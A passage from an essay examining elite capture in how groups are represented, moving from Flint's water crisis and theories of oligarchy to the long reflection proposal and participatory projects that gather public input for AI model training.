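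This did little harm in Flint, because the residents had almost no reason to disagree about the goal. Rich or poor, they all wanted the lead out of their water, and anyone could check a tap. If they had disagreed about whether to spend money on pipes or on schools, an instruction to pursue results wouldn't have settled which results to pursue, and the campaign's best-placed members would have had the most influence over that choice.

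### Were the residents deferring to scientists?

The residents did defer in Matheson's sense. Most of them couldn't measure lead, so they believed the figures because Virginia Tech reported them. They did more than include the scientists or give their testimony special weight. If constructive politics relies on deference, Táíwò can't object to deference as such.

But this deference had limits that Helen's lacked. The residents deferred because of the scientists' expertise, and only about what was in the water. They had raised the question themselves and collected the samples. The blood tests gave an independent check on the results. Pieper, Martin and colleagues' research paper on the findings, *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, lists Walters as a co-author and "Citizen Scientist".

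These safeguards applied to the measurements but not to who spoke for Flint. In 2018, more than 60 residents signed a letter accusing Edwards of obstructing their efforts to organize themselves, abusing his authority and insulting them. He had recently filed a complaint against a professor on another research project in the city. Worth-Nelson, in a local magazine, quotes the signers saying they "have never asked Mr. Edwards to speak for us". Edwards's team, Flint Water Study (2018), called the letter part of a campaign of unprofessional attacks and answered it point by point. Edwards also sued three critics for $3 million, including Melissa Mays, a resident who had helped lead the lawsuit over the pipes. Associated Press (2019) reported that a judge dismissed the suit that year.

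According to the signers, Edwards had become a spokesperson for people who hadn't chosen him. His authority came from expertise rather than membership in the group, but the problem was similar. The letter doesn't show what most residents thought of him, since the signers were also a self-selected few in a city of nearly 100,000. Although the alliance had a good way to measure lead in the water, it apparently had no agreed way to decide who could speak for the city.

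### Do new organizations grow new elites?

The sociologist Robert Michels would have expected something like this. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties, especially Germany's Social Democrats, because their commitment to equality should have made them the least likely to have a ruling elite, but he found one there too. Thousands of members can't run a party in meetings, so they delegate the job to officials. These officials gain skills and knowledge that the members lack, and control the party's funds and newspapers. Many members are grateful or uninterested and leave them in charge. The officials then start to protect their own positions, even when doing so undermines the party's aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

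Boal's party fits his law fairly well. After independence, it and its Cape Verdean offshoot ruled as the only legal parties until the early 1990s. Their leaders had built new institutions, but voters had no legal way to replace those leaders with a rival party.

Refusing to have officials doesn't solve the problem. Freeman, whose definition of an elite Táíwò uses, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that groups in the women's movement without formal leaders still had informal ones. These were usually friends who talked between meetings and had settled much of the business before anyone else arrived. Members could remove neither these friends nor the "stars" whom the press had picked. Freeman's solution was more structure, with groups choosing people democratically for specific tasks, holding them responsible to the group, rotating the tasks and sharing information widely.

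Freeman's rules will eventually fail if Michels is right that oligarchy is inevitable, but Michels's law has a well-known exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union where two parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. One reason was that officers who lost an election could return to a well-paid trade, so they had less cause to cling to power. The union was unusual, but its example suggests that the strength of an oligarchy depends on conditions that people can sometimes change.

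In the 2020 essay, Táíwò doesn't discuss whether constructive organizations would develop elites of their own. He concedes that a constructive approach "cannot guarantee full victory" and claims only that it makes the game "a little more competitive". He is writing about struggles against the state, but he could give the same modest answer to Michels. A new organization may well be captured, but members who can see its accounts and vote out its leaders have some chance of winning it back. People who aren't in the room have no comparable power over a spokesperson an audience has chosen.

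That reply works only for organizations with such controls, and Táíwò's demand for accountability doesn't specify any. Freeman's rules would supply some, as would Strolovitch's practices, such as decision rules that move poorer members' problems up the agenda. In Flint, the most effective control was external, because the 2017 settlement let residents' groups go back to court while the city was missing its deadlines. An organization that calls itself constructive but has no elections, published accounts or outside oversight might be just as easy to capture as a rule of deference.

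### Alcoff's questions and Salkin's duties

Building an institution takes years, and in the meantime people will keep speaking for others. The philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses how they should do it in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native women. A group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books made it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed. Alcoff thinks moving over is sometimes right, but she rejects the general rule that people should speak only for themselves. People can use that rule to avoid criticism and responsibility, and following it can leave an injustice unchallenged when the victims can't speak safely. Táíwò similarly criticizes deference as moral cowardice.

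Alcoff gives people who are about to speak for others four things to examine:

- why they want to speak, and whether they should resist the urge
- how their social position affects what they say and how others will hear it
- whether they are willing to be accountable and listen to criticism
- what effects their words are likely to have, including on the people they are speaking for.

Helen asked herself the first two questions and withdrew. The fourth might have changed her mind, because if nobody else took up the story, her withdrawal would not have helped the people in it. The questions are useful to someone with a deadline and no power over immigration law or school admissions. But the speaker judges her own answers, and an ambitious spokesperson can easily persuade herself that hers are good enough.

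In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin puts more emphasis on the people being represented. She argues that informal representatives have a duty to consult the people they speak for, be open with them and welcome their criticism. They also have a duty to work toward justice for the group when dealing with outsiders. These duties come from the influence an audience gives someone, so even a person who never sought the role can have them.

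For Táíwò, meeting them might have meant telling Helen that he hadn't grown up in a neighborhood like the one in her story, and helping her find people who had. A reluctant spokesperson can also say that she speaks only for herself. But Freeman's "stars" did this and reporters ignored the disclaimer, so it works only if the audience cooperates.

Salkin's duties are more demanding than Alcoff's questions and give group members specific grounds for complaint, but they don't give members any power to remove a representative who ignores the complaint. The Flint residents' letter was the kind of criticism Salkin thinks representatives should welcome. Edwards considered it false and damaging, and the residents couldn't vote him out, so the dispute ended in federal court in Virginia.

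## Would a long reflection that consults marginalized people be captured in the same way?

Flint's residents agreed on what they wanted, and they could check with a sampling kit whether they had got it. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a far larger discussion whose participants would have to work out what to want. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend centuries or longer considering what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

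The idea is best known from two books, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to extracts in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes, Ord hopes the reflection would end in a "final answer" about which future is best. This would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord accepts that they might never converge, in which case he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. He guesses that the reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". In two 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggested 10,000 years and perhaps a million.

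MacAskill's main reason for a long reflection is that people have often been confident about morality and badly wrong. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, because he believed some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. MacAskill thinks that people today are probably making similar mistakes, and that humanity might spread them to other star systems if it expanded now.

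The example of Aristotle also suggests why a long reflection should consult marginalized people. He had plenty of time to reflect, but he lacked the evidence that enslaved people had, and he had less reason than they did to look for it. But an Athenian who wanted a slave's opinion would have found it much easier to ask a tutor in a friend's house than to reach the men who mined silver at Laurion.

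### Who would take part, and who would decide?

Ord writes about the reflection in the first person plural and treats humanity as a single agent. *Reading List Preview* asks who this "we" is. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, but the blogger points out that most people alive at the time weren't involved in it.

In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating, possibly after they had dealt with poverty and other urgent problems. He thought AI systems could supply arguments but people should make the moral judgments themselves, or hand them over only gradually. He called it reckless to tell AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He left open how to organize the debate and hoped others would work on it.

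In his book, MacAskill supports free speech, political experiments and cultural diversity, according to extracts in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He wants moral views to spread through reason, reflection and empathy, and doesn't think faster economic or population growth makes a society's views better. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) adds that he is wary of world government because he worries about moral uniformity.

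His later proposals are also fairly general about procedure. Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *Liberalism Forever* that in 2025 he suggested giving citizens access to superintelligent AI advisers to increase their power relative to their governments. In 2026 he proposed that humanity aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society has whatever it needs to steer itself toward a wonderful outcome. This would include better collective decision-making, but he treats the details as an open research question. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought, discusses whether most people would come to aim at the good, and whether trade and compromise could help if only some did.

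MacAskill has also considered a plan that would need no spokespeople, in which ten billion people each receive an equal share of the universe, about a thousand galaxies, and then trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well but might not be the best process, because many people might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. Ord also discusses dividing up the galaxies, but between worldviews. His version would need spokespeople, because a worldview, unlike a person, can't negotiate its own trades.

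Nobody has run a long reflection, so any prediction about whether an elite would capture one has to be based on these descriptions and on how existing institutions behave.

### Small advantages that add up

Suppose the organizers of a long reflection want to consult a marginalized group of 10,000 people, a tenth of whom are better off. Some members have the time to take part. Some of them join a committee that frames the questions, and the organizers accept some committee members as speaking for the group. At each stage, a better-off member has a 20% chance of getting through and a worse-off member has 10%. As in the earlier example, 30% of better-off members and 70% of worse-off members support some policy.

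| | Better off | Worse off | Better-off share | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 66% |
| Free to take part | 200 | 900 | 18% | 63% |
| Frame the questions | 40 | 90 | 31% | 58% |
| Accepted as speaking for the group | 8 | 9 | 47% | 51% |

The better-off tenth makes up 47% of those who remain, although no stage favored them by more than two to one. Each stage doubles the ratio of better-off to worse-off members, so it rises from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and 8:9. If the ratio doubles again when the organizers choose who will declare the matter settled, better-off members will make up about 64% of that final body, and only 44% of the body will support a policy that two-thirds of the group wants. Someone inspecting any one stage would find a modest imbalance and might not think it worth correcting.

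Real stages could be more or less biased than these. At the first stage, a debate that lasts for generations will attract people who like debating and have the time. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that such people may come to believe that anyone who disagrees with them just hasn't reflected enough. Bright has much the same worry about the achievement thesis.

The people who frame the questions can leave some out. A discussion of the best future for humanity might focus on population size and space settlement and never get to what the descendants of slaveholders owe to the descendants of slaves. If the committee doesn't ask about this, the group's spokespeople may not get a chance to raise it, even if they represent the group well.

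Even a 10,000-year reflection would need spokespeople. If 10 billion people each addressed everyone for one minute, one after another without a break, they would take about 19,000 years. They could talk in small groups, but someone would have to report each group's conclusions to the others. MacAskill's AI systems might summarize what everybody said, but the same problem would then arise in how they summarize it.

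The last stage is especially hard to get right. According to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one flaw that makes humans unready for powerful technology is that they don't realize how bad they are at philosophy. People with this flaw would probably end the reflection too early. Goldstein and Salib consider having an artificial superintelligence do the whole reflection in an hour. They think forcing society to obey its conclusions would be illiberal. If the AI instead argued for its conclusions like anybody else, they suspect it would struggle to persuade people of anything very unfamiliar.

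### The people who would write the rules

A long reflection would need rules before it began, and the people already interested in humanity's long-term future would be well placed to write them. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that these people are an elite. Cremer and Kemp examine the academic field that studies human extinction and other catastrophes, and count both *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* among the books that its dominant approach has influenced. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the field receives disproportionate funding from millionaires and billionaires.

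Cremer and Kemp think this affects how the field frames its questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humans living sustainably and equitably on Earth for the next billion years without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would nuclear extinction. A farmer who hoped for that future would be joining a discussion in which it was already defined as a catastrophe.

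Cremer and Kemp describe the dominant approach as a combination of three beliefs: that a future population with more total well-being is better, that humans should explore becoming something more than human, and that the far future should often decide what people do now. Under a quarter of philosophers in one survey they cite favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the first belief. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey sampled the field itself, so they are better evidence that the beliefs are unusual than evidence of who holds them in Oxford. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be true, but they object to relying on only one such view when the moral questions are so uncertain. They recommend surveys and democratic deliberation.

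Cremer and Kemp's complaint is about who would do the consulting, while Táíwò's is about who would be consulted. Each problem could make the other worse. A research institute in Oxford will find it easier to contact a Nigerian philosopher than a Nigerian farmer, and the philosopher is more likely to share the institute's idea of which questions matter. Cremer and Kemp themselves worked at Oxford and Cambridge when they posted the first version of their paper in 2021, so the field's critics had been selected in some of the same ways.

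An advocate of the long reflection could reply that its purpose is to improve on its founders' initial views. But the founders may have to settle some important questions first. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that the steps needed to make humanity safe would involve the very decisions people are supposed to postpone until the reflection. For example, a treaty banning a dangerous technology would need an enforcement body, and today's governments and their advisers would have to decide which countries controlled that body when they wrote the treaty.

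### Hanson's objection

Ord and MacAskill want to postpone irreversible changes. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that such changes happen all the time. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that is extremely hard to undo. For example, millions of people bought cars, and cities grew up around roads. Hanson thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would require coordination far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war does, and he would call it world government.

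He also expects people to get used to a static world, and many to prefer it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it from ending, and the regime might continue forever.

Hanson doesn't say in this post that a global elite would be in charge. In Overcoming Bias' *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he argues that the world already has a close substitute for world government, a culture of elites who talk to one another often and successfully press authorities everywhere to adopt their views on regulation. If he is right, these elites would probably strongly influence any body that had to approve major changes.

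A consensus rule would also give more power to the elite within a marginalized group. Suppose that ending the reflection requires 80% of the vote. The better-off tenth couldn't block it alone if all 10,000 members voted, but they could with 47% of the delegates. They might not want to, but comfortable people generally have less reason to end the reflection quickly.

A long reflection could sacrifice a lot of economic growth. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. They argue that a 200-year reflection on how to prepare for such a change would have to block the growth that causes it. Poorer people would have the most to lose, unless poverty had already been ended, as MacAskill suggested. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could make people less rational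 and less capable of moral progress.

Ord's proposals are milder than the regime Hanson describes. In passages that Hanson quotes, Ord favors the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and warns that a single world state could lock in bad values. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the post, one commenter argues that a long reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as reversing them is possible in principle. Another answers that if difficulty doesn't matter, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a reflection meant to stop most change. A reflection with few rules would give an elite less power to capture, but it would also do less to keep humanity's options open.

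### What security and time could fix

MacAskill's version of the long reflection would remove some of today's filters. If nobody were poor, nobody would miss the debate to work a second job. Small improvements at each stage would also compound. If better-off members were only 1.1 times as likely as others to pass each of the three stages, they would make up 13% of those who remained, instead of 47%.

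But once poverty had ended, the people who had experienced it would eventually die. Participants a century later would have to learn about it from records, most of which would come from people who could write or who knew someone who would write about them. Historians can't interview the others after they die. This is a reason to collect testimony from the worst-off people now, even if a long reflection never happens.

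The reflection's length is an advantage only if the organizers keep recruiting from the entire group. If each generation's participants chose their successors from their own children and students, a two-to-one preference for better-off people would double the ratio of better-off participants to others every generation. After ten generations, the better-off tenth of the group would have over 99% of the places.

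Some moral questions may not divide a group by advantage. Rich and poor members might split in much the same proportions over the moral importance of animals, and then unequal selection of delegates would do no harm. They are more likely to disagree with each other about who should own other planets. According to Goldstein and Salib, MacAskill worries that the first country or company to grab resources in space might keep them indefinitely. The organizers could check for such divisions by polling a small random sample of the group before deciding how much to rely on its delegates.

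MacAskill might also reply that if there is a correct moral view, it doesn't matter who discovers it. He hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it, and says he would be more suspicious of the idea of a correct view if they didn't. But people might converge because they have all passed through the same filters. As with the thousand voters who copied eleven columnists, their agreement would then contain fewer independent judgments than it seemed to. It would be more convincing if several assemblies agreed after choosing their members in different ways, such as by lottery and by election. The political experiments MacAskill supports could include such assemblies.

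### Conclusions that nobody can reopen

Some of the damage in Flint was permanent, but the city could stop adding to it by returning to Detroit's water. If people settle the stars on the basis of a mistaken conclusion, they may have no similar way to stop the harm. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes a passage in which MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but find much harder to change after it sets.

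Suppose people review a mistaken conclusion every 25 years and have a 50% chance of correcting it each time. The mistake will last 50 years on average. If the chance is 10%, the mistake will last an average of 250 years, and if nobody can reopen the question, the mistake will last as long as civilization does. So the same bias in choosing participants does far more harm when the conclusion is permanent.

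Capture also makes correction less likely. Reviewers who got their places the same way as the original participants will tend to repeat their mistake, so reopening a question is most useful when different people do it. Those with the most at stake may not exist yet. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point out that future people can't advocate for their own interests in politics or markets. Anyone who speaks for them today does so without their authorization, and no poll can show whether she is right. If today's decisions are reversible, future people will at least be able to object once they exist.

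Keeping everything reversible may be impossible. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Without them, he thinks, the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the rest. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection could lock in values too, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

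The founders would have to write the rules about who may take part among the first, and those rules would perhaps be among the hardest to change. An elite that controlled them could choose who judged the arguments, so it wouldn't need to win any particular one. The founders could limit this by making the rules expire after a generation and having people chosen by lottery write the new ones.

They would also have to decide how many votes it takes to end the reflection. With a bare majority, a captured assembly could commit everyone's descendants to its mistake, while with a near-unanimity rule, a small elite that benefits from the status quo could keep the reflection going. Delay is the easier mistake to correct, as long as the elite can't block every vote to end the reflection, but people who needed the postponed changes will have died without them.

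## Would an AI system trained on representative voices be captured in the same way?

AI companies have begun asking members of the public how their language models should behave. These programs learn to write by processing enormous amounts of human text. Developers then train them further (fine-tune them) on people's ratings of their answers or on a list of written rules. Some developers have tried to get those ratings and rules from a representative set of people, hoping that the model will serve everyone better.

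For a marginalized person's views to affect a model in this way, five things have to go well:

- The text the model learned from includes writing by people like her.
- Researchers recruit her, or people like her, to rate answers or discuss rules.
- The people whom researchers treat as speaking for her group know what life is like for members like her.
- The method of combining everyone's answers doesn't lose hers.
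- The developer changes the model in response.

Small advantages at each of these points would add up, as they would in a long reflection. They should be easier to measure here because several developers have published their methods and data.

### What the model has already read

By the ITU's estimate, about 2 billion people don't use the internet, so they write little of the online text that models learn from. The models may still learn a great deal about them, but from what journalists, officials and landlords write.

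This early imbalance can distort the later consultation too. Developers usually ask people to compare several model-written answers to the same request. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether these answers cover what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the answers to reflect different values. These ranged from more religious and traditional to more secular, and from stressing economic and physical security ("survival" values) to stressing individual autonomy.

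People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and autonomy, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model wrote a set of four answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security.

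Someone who is grieving and wants comfort from her faith may therefore have to choose among four secular replies, and her rating will show which one she disliked least. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn these missing preferences even from PRISM, which they consider the most diverse earlier dataset of this kind. PRISM's participants came from all over the world, but models had still written the replies they chose from.

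The problem is partly fixable. When the researchers asked a single model for four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share that included an answer about security rose to 53%. This suggests that the models had learned about these values but didn't express them by default.

The main results show a shortage of answers that stress economic security, but they compare people with models, not richer people with poorer ones. They therefore don't show that poorer people prefer the missing answers, so the shortage may not be an example of the shift away from material problems that Táíwò complains about.

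### Who gets asked

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't include race because their survey company didn't track it.

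They also required participants to have recently read a news article about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this screen had produced many spammy submissions. They thought the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But it required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. A hotel cleaner who knew what ChatGPT was but had never read an article about generative AI would have failed. The sample had the right share of people on low incomes, but only those who had recently read and talked about AI news. Reweighting can't correct this, because it only changes how much the people already in the sample count.

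In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice and rated the answers. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset as a whole skews white, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. About 89% of participants were somewhat or very familiar with language models.

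For its *Collective alignment* project (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive requests. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to be able to read English. In a country where English is mostly a school subject, this requirement probably favors people who stayed in school longer. One request in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the survey, concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where the official language is French. A woman in a polygynous marriage there could have judged the answers only if she read English.

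Meta went further than the others by making its survey of 15,000 people representative by education and region as well as age and gender. People read the answers in a language of their own country. The company then built Community Alignment, a much larger dataset for training models, with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Zhang and colleagues describe that dataset as balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but don't list education.

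| Project | People | Representative or balanced by | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (2023) | 1,002 | Age, gender, income, geography | Had read about and discussed generative AI |
| PRISM, British and American samples (2023) | At least 300 each | Age, ethnicity, gender | English speakers on Prolific |
| OpenAI's survey (2025) | About 1,000 | A "wide spread" by age, gender, race, education and AI use | Could read English |
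| Meta's survey (2025) | 15,000 | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US | None comparable |
| Meta's Community Alignment (2025) | Five countries | Age, gender, ethnicity | None comparable |

Even the best of these samples could miss the worse-off members of a marginalized group. Suppose 20% of a country's people are Black and 40% are graduates. A sample of 100 with 20 Black people and 40 graduates is representative on both counts, even if all 20 Black participants are graduates. To rule this out, researchers need to report education within each racial group.

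Kirk and colleagues link every rating to an anonymous profile that includes ethnicity, education and employment, so anyone can work out the composition of each group. Nobody can do this for race with Anthropic's data. OpenAI published aggregated statistics about its participants, but participants can vary widely on each characteristic overall without varying widely within each group.

Smaller projects tend to be less informative. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects had recruited their participants. Researchers usually started the recruitment themselves, mostly through organizations, social media, advertisements and formal events. Many left out details of how they had done it, so readers can't check whether the participants were unusually privileged. Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers they already knew of, and say that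 their personal networks biased the selection.

### Who counts as speaking for a group

The samples so far were meant to represent a country. Other projects approach a particular marginalized group, and usually start with its organizations.

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, plan a collection of recordings by queer speakers. Developers need such recordings because most speech datasets include few or no people outside the two usual gender categories. Sheppard and colleagues warn that relying on Queer in AI, a community of queer AI researchers and an obvious partner, could skew the data toward people with "historical privilege", because most of its members come from richer countries and speak English. Its members also work in AI research, which most queer people don't. A developer who asked them what queer people want from a voice assistant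 would be in much the same position as Helen when she called Táíwò.

The researchers suggest contacting more community groups around the world and stating openly who is still missing. They don't expect any single project to include every perspective. Outreach may also miss people who would be in danger if they took part. A recording can identify a speaker and reveal that she is queer, so someone whose family or employer would punish her for being queer has good reason to stay away. The volunteers are therefore likely to be safer than the people who most need protection.

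StammerTalk, a project on stuttered speech, shows what a community can still add. Researchers who stutter opened it to anyone in the online stuttering community. Other scientists had recommended strict security for recordings of people with speech-related disorders, but StammerTalk's community members argued for releasing theirs publicly. An outsider who followed the scientists' advice would have given these members protection they didn't want. But as Sheppard and colleagues point out, the core researchers designed the project without the other speakers, and people who stutter but avoid online groups might have preferred more privacy.

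Working with many organizations reduces the influence of any one of them. For a doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 30 community organizations in Montréal spent two years helping to build a dataset about inclusive public spaces. It contains 37,710 comparisons between images of public places. The organizations supplied 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. Mushkani fine-tuned an image generator on the dataset and asked residents to compare the results with the original generator's. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favored the fine-tuned version, 300 favored the original and 1,100 were neutral.

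So the organizations' input helped more often than it hurt, but over half the time it made no difference that residents cared about. Mushkani argues that neutral answers should lead to more discussion instead of being forced into a preference. Neutral answers could also come disproportionately from particular people. If wheelchair users found both images equally impassable, an overall preference of 700 to 300 would not show this. Each organization also still chooses whom to send to a workshop, and that choice can favor educated or agreeable members, as it did among patients in British mental health services.

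### How researchers combine the answers

Participants in Anthropic's project used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements and adding new ones. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation, including "The AI should always ask questions to better understand what is required of it."

Software divided the participants into two opinion groups, based on how they voted. The score of each statement was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

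score = agreement in group A × agreement in group B

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among those statements was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Popular statements did win, but the threshold was much stricter than a majority. A statement with 60% support in both groups would have scored just 0.36. The researchers chose this scoring rule because it also stops a large opinion group from outvoting a small one.

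A near-consensus rule protects groups of people who vote alike, but members of a marginalized group may be scattered across both opinion groups. Suppose that people with little schooling make up a tenth of each opinion group. If they all oppose a statement and 95% of everyone else supports it, agreement in each group is 85.5%, the score is 0.731, and the statement passes. If they all want a different statement and 80% of everyone else does too, agreement is 82%, the score is 0.672, and the statement fails. The rule therefore passes widely popular statements over a minority's objections and rejects statements that the minority needs but others find somewhat controversial.

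The researchers had started the process with 21 statements of their own, including one that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". The 75 principles in the final constitution don't include that one, but they do include one about being accessible and flexible to people with disabilities, which participants themselves had proposed in three statements. Apparently a sample of the general public can sometimes notice a disadvantaged group's needs without anyone speaking for the group.

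OpenAI's researchers combined answers differently. For each request, survey participants rated a handful of criteria from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Hitzig and colleagues published the results in two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per request, even when they conflict. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria that participants rated highly. The researchers say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

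The full version scores an answer by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose a request is about eviction, and one participant who has been evicted writes that the answer should mention help for tenants who can't read the notice. Only she rates that criterion. If she gives it a 10, it is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. A criterion about sounding neutral, which 16 people give an average of 6, is worth 6 × 2 = 12. She has more weight here than in a vote, where the 16 would count 16 times as much as she does. But the other participants never see her criterion, so they have no chance to agree with it.

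Her point might also be lost before the scoring. The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were irrelevant, contradictory or unclear. One deleted entry read "No resignation form updated,". Anthropic's project also removed statements too badly phrased to understand, although the team rewrote them where it could. Removing them is sensible, since nobody can train a model on a sentence nobody understands. But people with less education, or who are writing in a second language, probably write more such sentences, so the cleaning can exclude more of their views without either project intending it.

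### Who decides what to change

The public's constitution did affect the model that Anthropic trained on it. Huang and colleagues compared this model with an otherwise identical one trained on the company's constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

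It was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions. On a test based on opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for objectivity, which made the model more likely to decline to give a political opinion. People can therefore want a model that doesn't voice their opinions, so a mismatch between a model's opinions and a group's isn't necessarily a sign of capture.

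Participants had limited control over the result. The research team decided which statements were out of scope, how many ideas to keep and how to word the final principles. It removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do this. Huang and colleagues list these decisions and acknowledge that many were subjective.

According to OpenAI, participants' judgments agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec to the same answers. Where the two differed, OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to change. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company said it would be less likely to change the most fundamental rules. It had reasons for keeping control. For example, a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation, a risk that people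 ranking individual answers wouldn't consider. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such projects as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. At present that overstates what participants can do, because they gave the company information but it kept the power to ignore them. This limits what even a representative sample can achieve. The problem is separate from elite capture within a marginalized group, since the group's elite can't force the company to act either.

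According to Pandey and Saxena (2026) in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, public agencies have the same problem. They analyzed 22 documents about three American cases involving AI: a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit, and Oakland's law on buying surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record input that fits their categories, such as attendance figures and suggested improvements, and filter out demands not to use the system at all. In Detroit, officials fully documented a formal participation process that changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who spent years organizing against the city's use of facial recognition, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

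This filter could also favor a group's better-placed members, though Pandey and Saxena are more concerned with the power of the agencies. Someone who has worked in an office is more likely to know how to phrase a complaint as a suggestion that an official can write down. She may also be better able to keep attending meetings for years when they achieve nothing. The study can't show how often this happens, because it covers three cases that the researchers picked to illustrate different versions of the problem.

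Oakland came closest to giving residents real power because its law set binding rules for public review. But organizers immediately recognized that an exception for "exigent circumstances" could let the police avoid those rules. Pandey and Saxena contrast these cases with the Scandinavian workplace projects of the 1970s and 1980s that gave rise to participatory design. Workers in those projects had the backing of trade unions, which employers couldn't simply overrule. A court settlement gave Flint's residents similar backing. No comparable body represents the people who rate answers for an AI company.

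People who supply the original training text usually have even less say. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe participation as a ladder on which people must be informed and then consent before they gain agency, meaning power to shape the outcome. Participants in OpenAI's survey knew they were taking part and agreed to it. Someone whose old forum posts became training data may have done neither. When Reddit made deals with AI companies, moderators protested by making over 8,000 of its forums private, which ordinary users could not do.

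### Can a model stand in for a group?

Developers could ask a model to answer as a member of a group would, instead of recruiting anyone. This is cheap, and they can repeat it as often as they like.

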